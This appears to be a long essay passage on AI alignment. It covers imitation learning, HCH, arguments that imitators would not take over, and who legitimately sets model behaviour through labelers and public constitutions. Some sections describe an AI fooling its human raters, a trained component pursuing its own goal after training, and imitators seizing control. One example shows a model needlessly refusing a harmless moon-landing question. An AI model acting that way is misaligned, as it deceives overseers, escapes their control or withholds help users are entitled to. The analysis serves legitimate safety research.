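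Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges ways of building AI partly by their outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns the training objective. In Evan Hubinger's version, an objective is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that does perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. For a loss function L, this means that

if L(M*) = min L(M), then M* is trying to do what we want

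where M stands for any possible model. The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes. Inner alignment concerns what training actually produces, because a model can score well in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently later.

Imitation has an advantage over training on human ratings because we know how the optimal model would behave. In the ideal case, the model with the lowest loss acts exactly as its demonstrators do, so the objective is outer aligned if the demonstrators are trying to do what we want. Nobody knows what a model with the highest possible score from human raters would do, and it might get that score by producing outputs that fool them.

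Training compares an AI imitator with its demonstrators only on recorded histories, so choosing good demonstrators doesn't guarantee that the imitator will be as good as they are. The imitator would also have to match what they would have done in situations where nobody recorded them.

### A tree of copies

A perfect copy of one person can do only what that person can do. To get more ability without giving up imitation, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one human. The person at the top receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If the question is whether a town should build a flood barrier, the person at the top might ask one copy how often the river floods and another what a barrier would cost. The second copy could ask others about labour and materials.

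A developer could try to approximate HCH in steps:

1. Record a person answering questions alone, and train a model to imitate them.
2. Let the person answer harder questions with this model's help, and train a new model to imitate the person and helper together.
3. Repeat, so that each round adds another level to the tree.

Hubinger calls this imitative amplification and argues that it is probably outer aligned, since HCH is "just a bunch of humans". He adds that the humans must follow an instruction not to run arbitrary computer programs by passing the steps among themselves. Such a program could do things that none of them understood or wanted.

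Readers of his argument replied that human society is also made up of humans, and it often does things that no sensible member would choose. HCH could have this problem because each copy sees only part of the work. A copy asked which chemicals react most violently may not know that another copy is designing a weapon.

A larger tree also has more chances to go wrong. If each copy consults ten others and the tree has five levels, it contains 11,111 copies. Suppose one question in 10,000 would lead the person badly astray, perhaps because it contains a persuasive but false argument. If the copies all receive different questions, there is about a 67% chance that at least one goes astray. That copy may then pass the argument on to others, who are likely to find it persuasive too because they are copies of the same person.

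Another reader pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its instructions allow it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger agreed. He thought HCH made of real people with careful instructions was more likely to be too weak than misaligned, and that it made more sense to discuss HCH for a specific human than for a specific level of ability. On that view, a developer has to decide whom to copy before judging whether HCH is safe.

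### The argument from humans in general

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction, whoever the demonstrators are. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human. Imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from people, so better imitators should be less likely to do this.

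The argument does not require the demonstrators to be wise or even especially kind. But it covers only the risk of extinction, so a faithful imitator of ordinary people could still lie, steal or give bad advice as often as they do.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. The table gives their reconstructions of these arguments.

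| Source of the argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction needs a part that chooses what to think about, and that part seizes resources to predict better | That part has only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world |
| Paul Christiano, 2016 | The imitator suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies harmful "mistakes" they might slip in | Simpler explanations of the same data leave those beings out |
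| David Krueger, 2019 | "Achieve X in the best way" is easier to learn than "achieve X as a human would" | No human in the data takes over the world to finish a task, so the easier description doesn't fit |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goal imitates well in training and pursues that goal afterwards | Further training would probably wear that part away, because it adds nothing to accuracy |
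| Gwern Branwen, 2022 | The imitator takes its own past text for a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it | A human author could not write a plan that would work in the real world |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023 | Predicting people who plan requires a planner inside the imitator, which then plans to take control | The imitator uses the planner to predict a human's actions, and nothing carries out other plans |

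The reply to Hubinger and colleagues is one of the less certain ones, and Cohen and Hutter say it is not conclusive, because it depends on how the neural network is built. In the comments on Michael Cohen's 2019 essay *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger had also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns to plan with human limits and shortcuts, and that it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter's claim is about advanced imitators that are already accurate, so it is less reassuring about the period before that.

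The reply to Branwen depends on the imitator being no more capable than human authors. That may not hold when the imitator is sampled at a low temperature. Two of Zhang and colleagues' chess models outplayed everyone they had learned from when sampled this way, though that takes far less ability than taking over the world would.

The argument also applies only to pure imitators. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalised for departing from a purely predictive model. They find that the penalty does not reliably keep an advanced agent's behaviour close to that of the people it was meant to resemble. Choosing good demonstrators for the predictive model would therefore not be enough to make the finished assistant safe.

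### Unable or unwilling?

In April 2024 Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper, under its own title, on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter objected that no human has gained total control over humanity because no human has been able to. It was easy to imagine that some people would subjugate everyone else if they could. The distinction is clearer as a product:

P(takes control) = P(able to) × P(takes control, if able to)

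We know from history that the left side is very small. But if almost nobody has ever been able to take control, its small size is almost no evidence of what people would do if they could.

A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before they have enough to threaten humanity. Someone with $10 million would rarely take large risks to get $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid a sudden leap. There would probably be many imitators, so one would struggle to dominate the rest. Even a tyrant would want people around to admire them.

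The commenter agreed that most people would not want human extinction, but would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent. Neither side had data on this. The commenter also thought imitators were likely to be safe, but attributed this to their lack of extraordinary powers. This safety is weaker, since it would disappear if someone gave them such powers.

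Cohen's own 2019 essay shows how that might happen. He asked whether large numbers of imitators, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough, since each could monitor one person, though no human has ever had that many loyal copies. When another commenter asked whether so many imitators would be dangerous themselves, Cohen replied that controlling them would be like keeping power over a vast number of people, which rulers have managed before. He noted that the operators could easily watch every imitator and reward or punish them, and called this "a dictator's dream". That power makes the operators' character at least as important as the demonstrators'.

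### Proposals to choose the people

Cohen's essay was also an early proposal to select demonstrators. He imagined a household of people taking turns at a computer, responding to images, videos and other material. They could be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. A model would learn to predict what the household typed. If there were many households, the imitator could pick one at random and act like it for some time. In a more detailed version, each household's data carried a label, so the operator could choose which one to imitate. In the mixture formula, choosing a label gives one household nearly all of the weight.

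In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong proposes imitating people the developer considers wise, such as philosophers, scientists or policy advisers. The developer would fine-tune a model on all their writing and then make a separate version for each person, avoiding reinforcement learning if possible. The models would advise people, who would still make the decisions.

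Leong points out that it is easier to check whether an AI advisor imitates someone well than whether its advice is wise. If the person is alive, the developer can ask them whether they would say what the model said. The developer can also find questions where the model's predictions are uncertain and record the person's answers, or ask the person to write out reasoning they would normally skip. For a historical figure, the developer can leave some of the figure's writing out of the training data and test the model on it.

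Leong's most ambitious claim is that a developer who selects a person also selects how that person recognises unfamiliar situations and reasons about them. Wang and colleagues' experiments with bad advice offer some indirect support, because they suggest that fine-tuning a model in one field can change its character in others. But those models learned from machine-written answers, and it may be easier to make a model malicious than wise.

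The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that we first recognise good people by admiring them and then learn what goodness is by studying them. Some work on machine ethics applies this idea by having a machine learn from a moral exemplar. The appeal is that we can point to someone courageous or kind without first having to define courage or kindness.

### The person and the situation

All these proposals work only if the chosen person acts well in their own situation and the imitator's situation is similar enough for the same character to produce good behaviour there. Careful selection can establish the first condition but provides no evidence about the second.

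People know that someone who behaves well in one situation may behave badly in another. A kind nurse might make a cruel prison governor, and a careful accountant might become reckless after inheriting a fortune. One critic of HCH similarly observed that a person who wouldn't do something now might do it if they had a trillion dollars.

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or that someone has designed to fool them. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, and he calls their possible failures "human safety problems". Even a well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent pleasures they couldn't resist. In trying to help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

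Other people could also use AI to manipulate someone's values on purpose. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage, because they can easily measure whether the target has changed their mind. A system defending the target would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to learn. He suspects that people behave sensibly in only a small range of the situations they could face.

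One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures have evolved that seem to be conscious. He asks whether it would be all right to switch the game off, and whether it would matter if the player saved it first or if identical creatures existed in other copies of the game. Kindness alone doesn't settle these questions. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe answer, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

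Some readers were more optimistic. One noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that people might reach the right conclusions with enough time and friendly discussion, but thought they could be wrong for a long while first. Another reader trusted gut feelings more than reasoning, because they can stop someone whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai came to see reasoning and gut feelings as checks on each other. An imitator might learn only the reasoning, since a written answer shows the author's reasons but often leaves out the unease that made them reject a different answer.

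An imitator also faces situations that no human could. Suppose one argument in 10,000 would persuade an honest person to help with a fraud. A fraudster who tried 30 arguments on that person would have about a 0.3% chance of success, and the person would probably become suspicious long before the last argument. An imitator that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts, so the fraudster could try 30,000 arguments on it and have about a 95% chance of success.

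Dai pressed Cohen on similar differences in 2019. A member of the household remembers a childhood, while the imitator might have to invent one when asked. An imitator that manages other imitators may also realise that it is one itself, which nobody in the household had to cope with. Cohen answered that these worries were minor compared with the usual risks from AI, and that well-adjusted people would not end up killing everyone, however strange things became. This may well be true, but it assumes that people who are well adjusted at home stay that way in circumstances nobody has experienced, which is what selection was supposed to guarantee.

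The formal guarantees for imitation have the same condition. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability can be kept low with the imitator acting instead. This compares the imitator with the demonstrator in the imitator's place, so if power would corrupt the demonstrator in that position, the theorem doesn't protect against an imitator that perfectly copies the corrupted behavior.

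Dai suggests improving the situation as well as the person. He imagines an AI that ultimately answers to simulated people living in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, beyond the reach of manipulators. This is far from practical, but a developer can apply the same principle more modestly by giving an imitator work that its demonstrators did, limiting its access to money and other computers, and passing unfamiliar cases to a human. Cohen's household design already does the last of these, because the imitator hands control back whenever it expects to learn a lot from seeing what the humans do.

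By this standard, Leong's advisors are safer than a worldwide police force of Cohen's imitators would be, because wise people already give advice. But the more people use these advisors, the less their role resembles that of a human advisor. A human advisor with a blind spot about money may mislead a few dozen clients, while an imitator of that advisor could mislead millions in the same way.

### Who judges wisdom?

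Leong admits that wisdom is "highly contested" and that choosing wise people is subjective. He thinks it is better for this subjectivity to be open than hidden in the instructions to labelers, and suggests that different projects choose different people. The first advisors could also help find wise people the developer missed. This might widen the selection, but could also narrow it, since advisors may recognise their own kind of wisdom more easily than other kinds.

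Developers have little evidence for deciding whose demonstrations to use. Leong notes that it can take many different situations over a long time to tell whether someone is wise. Suppose a developer studies 50 difficult decisions a candidate has made and finds that the candidate acted well in all of them. Even if those decisions were a fair sample, the candidate could act badly in up to about 6% of such cases (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decisions without a failure.

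Those decisions also wouldn't be a fair sample of what the imitator will face. Hardly anyone has had the chance to abuse very great power, so most candidates have no record of handling it. Asking them what they would do with it would give only weak evidence, because anyone can say they would give it up. Choosing people for their admirable writing also favours those who are good at sounding admirable, and an imitator trained on their words could learn to sound that way without learning to act well.

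### One good person or many?

A developer who can't be sure of anyone's character might prefer to copy many people, so that no single bad choice determines how the imitator behaves. How well this works depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1 demonstrator in 1,000 would abuse a certain power whenever they had it, and the other 999 never would. The developer runs the imitator 1,000 times, giving it that power each time.

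If each of 1,000 runs independently imitates a random demonstrator, and each run has a 0.1% chance of containing an abuse, the chance that at least one run contains an abuse is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer instead picks one demonstrator at random for every run to imitate, abuse happens nearly always or never.

| Outcome over 1,000 runs | A random demonstrator in each run | One person in every run |
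|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one abuse | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of abuses | 1 | 1 |
| Average number, if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Chance of more than ten | About 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |

Both options lead to the same number of abuses on average, so the choice depends on whether a single abuse would be a disaster. If one run could release a deadly virus, copying one person is far safer, because an AI that imitates the mixture has many chances to act like the rare bad demonstrator. If each abuse is a theft that the developer can detect and repair, the mixture is safer, because it almost never produces a thousand thefts at once.

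Better screening that removed nine out of ten abusers would lower the chance of at least one abuse from 63% to about 10% with the mixture, and from 0.1% to 0.01% with one person. But developers run popular systems far more than 1,000 times. Over a million runs, even the screened mixture is almost certain to produce at least one abuse.

The contrast assumes that abuse is a fixed trait. If every demonstrator would give in to temptation once in 1,000 chances, a copy of one person would have the same 63% risk as the mixture, provided the runs were independent. A low sampling temperature would remove such rare lapses, but if the situation corrupted most demonstrators, a low temperature would make the imitator abuse the power in every run.

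Copies of one person also share that person's faults, so they are poor at checking one another. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw in a plan. Three reviewers with unrelated blind spots would all overlook it only 0.1% of the time. If the reviewers are three copies of one person and the blind spot is part of that person's character, the chance stays at 10%. This is the best reason for Leong's suggestion to consult several advisors, so that one advisor's poor judgement in a new situation does less damage. But if the developer fine-tuned all the advisors from the same pretrained model, they would be less independent than the people they imitate.

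A developer could combine the advantages by requiring imitators of two different people to approve any use of a dangerous power. If 1 person in 1,000 is an abuser, both approvers would be abusers in about one case in a million, so the chance of an abuse in 1,000 runs would be about 0.1%, as low as with one person. A bad choice of demonstrator would also no longer affect every run. This calculation only covers people who were bad to begin with. If having the power would corrupt 30% of decent people, both approvers would be corrupted in 9% of runs, and the developer would do better to withhold the power than to look for better people to copy.

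## By what right does a small hired group set the behaviour many users receive?

Ouyang and colleagues asked whom they had aligned InstructGPT to, and named their labelers, themselves and OpenAI's customers rather than humanity as a whole. The labelers wrote the demonstrations and compared the model's outputs. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons and all of those for reinforcement learning, so their needs largely determined the situations the model was trained on.

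None of these groups represents the public well. The labelers were doing a paid job and couldn't see where a customer would use an answer. A customer might want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. Most customers had come from a waiting list that started with OpenAI's own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method can align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, not that any of the three groups is the right source of preferences.

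The disclaimer is honest, but it doesn't give anyone a right to choose. Developers and their defenders have offered several justifications, but most hold for only some of the labelers' decisions.

### Defences of a small team

Labelers' right to shape a model's behaviour needs justifying because they do more than carry out instructions. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, except when one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject. Labelers had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly". In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Labelers have even more freedom when they write demonstrations than when they judge outputs, because they aren't choosing from a fixed set of answers. To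 limit costs, OpenAI also had only one labeler judge most of the training comparisons, so nobody else's opinion could outweigh that person's.

Labelers and civil servants both use discretion under rules that other people wrote, so a defender could compare them. But civil servants' rules come from a legislature that voters can replace, and a citizen can usually appeal against their decisions. A labeler's rules come from a company. If labelers only followed those rules, we would have to ask by what right the researchers wrote them.

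Competence is a better defence of using a small hired group, at least for most of the work. Someone who can fix a bug doesn't need a public mandate to show a model how. In OpenAI's incomplete annotations, only 0.3% of the demonstration prompts asked for a moral judgement and 8.6% for opinionated content. But 0.3% of ten million conversations is 30,000, and it is unclear what competence would mean on moral questions. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how much they agreed with its researchers, which shows that applicants could predict the researchers' views, not that those views were right. Even on factual questions, competence doesn't clearly favour a small team of similar people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites research on voting about facts suggesting that a more diverse group is less likely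 to miss something important.

Users who dislike an assistant can also leave, which gives developers a reason to care what users think. But there are few leading suppliers, and switching helps only if another one behaves differently. All 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned the same way on values. Users can change an assistant's tone or give it standing instructions, and some can run an open model themselves. But many people never change the settings, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model's defaults are powerful. Some of the people affected aren't users at all. If an employer uses an assistant to sort job applications, the applicants can't switch to a different one.

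OpenAI said it hired only about 40 labelers so that researchers could communicate closely with a small group working full time. That is a good reason for a small team to do the work, but not for the same team to settle contested questions, since a developer could let thousands of people decide on the rules and still hire 40 to apply them.

### Imitation as a voting rule

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a dying relative the full prognosis. Of 40 labelers who each write the same number of demonstrations, 24 would advise telling the relative now, and 16 would advise waiting until the relative asks. Training and sampling combine the labelers' views much as an election would, though nobody holds a vote. A model that imitates this 60/40 split would advise telling the relative now 60% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and always at temperatures near zero.

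At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator follows a rule known as random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite option. Every labeler has the same influence, and none can gain by writing an answer they don't believe in, because their answer only matters when the draw picks them. But two users who ask the same question get conflicting advice 48% of the time.

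At a temperature near zero, the imitator follows plurality rule, in which the option with the most first choices wins outright. Everyone gets the same advice, but the answers of 16 labelers have no effect. If users are also split 60/40, plurality gives 60% of them the answer they favour, compared with 52% under random dictatorship, but the same 40% always lose. A temperature of 0.5 falls between the two rules and gives the larger group more than its share. An engineer who lowers the temperature to reduce errors is therefore also changing the voting rule, probably without thinking of it that way.

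Elections become stranger with three options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who could be labelers deciding how to answer a question about assisted dying. The labelers could set out the arguments (A), decline and suggest someone to talk to (B), or first ask why the user wants to know (C). Four labelers rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | A | B | C |
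|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator at temperature 1 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitator at temperature 0.5 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Imitator near temperature 0 | | Always | |
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | | | Wins |
| Instant runoff (drop the option with fewest first places, then recount) | Wins | | |
| Ranked pairs (compare two at a time, and drop the narrowest majority if they form a circle) | | Wins | |

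The same 23 people can get any of the three answers, depending on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues note that a written answer can be treated as the response a person prefers out of all possible ones. But it reveals only a first choice. The last three rules also require each labeler's opinion of the other options, so a developer with only demonstrations couldn't use them. InstructGPT's labelers also ranked outputs, and such rankings contain some of this information.

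The example also shows how much power the handbook has. If it forbade C, four of C's supporters would write A and two would write B, so A would lead by 12 to 11. An imitator at a temperature near zero would then switch from B to A, even though it would never have given C. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair of options without regard to the others, unless one person dictates the result. A developer therefore has to choose which of these properties to give up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys similar results for training on human judgements of outputs, including conditions under which the standard methods provably break rules that a fair vote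 should obey.

Real training resembles an election even less than these examples suggest, because labelers who write more demonstrations have more influence, and whose demonstrations matter depends on the prompt. The team is also small, so it may not reflect what most users want. If 55% of users favour one of two answers and a developer draws 40 labelers at random from those users, there is a 21% chance that most of the team favours the other answer and a 10% chance of a tie. In the first case, a model run at a temperature near zero would give every user the answer that the minority of users favours. With 1,000 labelers, the chance of such a majority would be below 0.1%.

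Sometimes the best response to disagreement is to keep more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness might count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, since any single answer leaves something out. They also mention voting rules that elect several options, which the model could list in one response. In the example of the dying relative, explaining when each approach tends to work would probably serve most users better than either piece of advice alone. Ouyang and colleagues propose letting different groups use models conditioned on their own preferences, though they add that such models could still affect everyone else.

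### What could make the choice legitimate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers shouldn't try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. People will go on disagreeing about morality, so he looks for principles they could still accept as fair. One way to find them is to use a fair procedure, which gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the result may still accept it if they had the same chance as others to influence it.

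InstructGPT's procedure does badly by this standard. Someone could influence the model by being registered with the right vendor and agreeing with OpenAI's researchers on a test. Neither has much to do with whether that person's view of assisted dying should reach other people. This hardly matters for most of the work, such as extracting names from an article, because nobody has a moral stake in how the model does it.

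Gabriel also distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict even for a single user. Someone who asks for help drafting a furious resignation letter has given a clear instruction that may go against their interests. A labeler who writes the letter and one who suggests waiting a day are following different ideas of alignment, though both could call their answer helpful.

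Kirk and colleagues are more suspicious of the word "alignment". They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that unites people because it has no fixed meaning. Almost everyone can support "alignment with human values" until someone has to write guidelines and hire labelers. The developer then decides what the phrase means, and therefore whose values count. On this view, a developer that claims to follow human values is hiding a choice it has already made. Kirk and colleagues mostly recommend openness. They want developers to state which qualities they want, who defined them, and whether they treat disagreement between labelers as error or as information. Critics could then dispute these choices but would still have no control over them.

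Publishing a model's principles also opens them to public criticism without giving the public control over them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution lets the public understand and debate a model's values more easily than a mass of crowd workers' choices does. This is surely right, since nobody could work out a policy on assisted dying by reading InstructGPT's 33,000 sets of rankings. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. But Anthropic decides what to do with that feedback and can rewrite the document whenever it likes, whereas political constitutions bind the people in power.

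A developer could also accept outside limits. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic cite the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, along with other human rights law. These standards carry more authority than a company's own preferences because many governments have endorsed them. They could also protect a minority from a public vote that went against it. But they are too general to settle most of what labelers decide, such as how blunt to be with a frightened patient.

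OpenAI has written that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Several projects have tried to collect such input, and their effects on the models people use have varied.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) dealt with classifiers that decide whether an online comment is toxic. A normal classifier learns the majority's label. The paper's model instead learned to predict how each individual labeler would judge a new comment. The person running the system chose the make-up of a jury, such as how many women or Black people it should include. The system then drew matching labelers from the data, predicted their verdicts and combined them. Practitioners who were asked to compose juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

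These people labelled comments and wrote no demonstrations, but the idea carries over to the mixture formula. In ordinary imitation, the weight p(k|h) of each demonstrator depends on how much they wrote and how well the history fits them. A developer could set the weights openly instead:

π(a|h) = Σ_k w_k π_k(a|h)

Here w_k is the weight the developer gives to demonstrator k. The difficulty is learning a separate π_k for each person, because predicting the essay someone would write is much harder than predicting whether they would call a comment toxic, and InstructGPT had only about 325 demonstration prompts per labeler.

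Each juror is also a model's prediction of how a real labeler would judge a comment. The labeler never sees the comment and can't object to the verdict, and if the model has little data on someone, it may fall back on what is typical of that person's group. Whoever picks the jury still has the power. *Jury Learning* makes that power visible, which is an improvement, but the system was a research prototype, and its 14% figure refers to decisions in a study, not changes in a deployed model.

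### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools couldn't track. It excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data.

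The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275. The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into groups by how they voted, and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s then received the score

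GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement accepted by 95% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller scores 0.62. One accepted by 82% of both scores 0.67, even though slightly fewer people accept it overall. The final cutoff was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if it is large enough and votes differently enough for the software to identify it as a group. If a statement offended 5% of people in each group and everyone else accepted it, it would score 0.90 and pass easily. Disabled people or members of a small religion could be in that 5%.

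The researchers reworded the chosen statements as principles and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's standard constitution, with everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour to aim for instead of bad behaviour to avoid. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, and the standard model refused to answer.

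Letting the public write the rules did little harm to the model's abilities. The public model scored 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 85.2% for the standard model. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. However, a table in the paper labels this score "harmfulness", so which model raters favoured here is a little uncertain.

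The public model answered political survey questions less like Americans do, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People don't necessarily want an assistant that shares their views. If a developer hired demonstrators whose opinions mirrored the population's and let them answer political questions as they liked, fewer people might approve of the resulting model.

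The public's influence had limits even in this experiment. The participants had no part in the human feedback about helpfulness that both models also learned from. They also did not rank the principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them. Most people agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but they disagree about what to tell a dying relative when those principles conflict.

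Huang and colleagues' public model was an experiment. When Anthropic announced the results, it said that the deployed Claude relied on a constitution curated by its own employees. It later reported that it had added one principle from this research on public input, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution used to train its deployed Claude 3 models. To find out whether that principle changed Claude's answers, Anthropic would have to compare Claude 3 with a version trained without it.

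### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI wanted to know whether the public agreed with its Model Spec. By February 2025 it had begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August it published results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States.

Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy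 theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this training. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and another set could have produced a different figure.

To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model propose amendments and test whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the participants' explanations and drafted changes, noticing things the model missed, including what participants valued in a conversation where someone hinted at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It was less likely to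 change rules that had more authority in the Model Spec.

This was closer to consultation than to voting. OpenAI set the questions, interpreted the answers and had the final say, and it didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, which is a sensible way to find improvements few people will oppose but leaves out the contested cases, where the lack of a mandate matters most. However, the internal reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about. For example, a person ranking answers to one political prompt isn't asked what would happen if someone used the same permission to manipulate millions of voters.

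According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on this public input. The Model Spec describes how deployed models should behave, so a change to it isn't a measured change in their behaviour. The release notes for the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention public input as a reason for any changes.

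A successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), paired contested prompts with rubrics intended to show why people preferred one response to another. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that the researchers had held back, and revealed differences in behaviour between models in the GPT-5 family. Reasons are more useful than a bare ranking to anyone who wants to challenge a decision, because two people may prefer the same answer for opposite reasons. But Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a prototype method and a dataset for others to use, so it is evidence of better measurement but not of public influence on a deployed model.

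### The labelers' own position

Labelers influence the behaviour users receive but have very little control over it. The developer can change their instructions, reject their answers or end their contracts, and labelers rarely find out what the model learned from them.

All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey about their work on InstructGPT said the instructions were clear, and nearly all felt fairly paid, although six found the work repetitive. But the survey didn't ask whether they agreed with the instructions or wanted any say in them. Unhappy labelers may also have been less likely to answer their employer's survey.

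Later reporting on other companies is less favourable. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that people who rated the answers of Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic, started at $16 an hour as generalists and $21 as specialists. One rater said the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. That month WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors working on these products had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions. These workers mainly judged and corrected a model's answers, but deadlines and job insecurity would probably affect written demonstrations at least as much, since a good answer takes longer to write than to judge.

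These conditions raise a question of fairness to the workers, and they also weaken the claim that the model reflects anyone's values. A labeler with 15 minutes and an insecure contract has good reason to write what the reviewer will accept. If 24 of 40 labelers recommend telling a dying relative the truth because they expect the reviewer to like it, they are repeating the reviewer's opinion rather than giving their own. Anthropic said it hadn't known about Surge AI's list of approved websites, which suggests that the developer may not know whose opinion its labelers are following.

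Pay doesn't reflect influence on users either. The raters in Huang and colleagues' evaluation earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time, while former investment bankers later earned $150 an hour for work on financial models. The bankers earned more because their skills are scarcer. But showing a model how to comfort someone may affect far more conversations than showing it how to value a company.

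The public has a better claim than 40 contractors to settle contested questions about how the model should behave. Employees don't usually decide what their company sells, and a large public vote would mean little if labelers could ignore a rule it had approved. Labelers have a stronger claim to decent pay, enough time, a right to refuse disturbing tasks, and a safe way to object to an instruction than to more say over the model's behaviour. A developer could let them mark any instruction they think is wrong while still answering as instructed, then publish how many objected to each one. This would take little effort, and it would separate what the labelers believe from what the company paid them to write.
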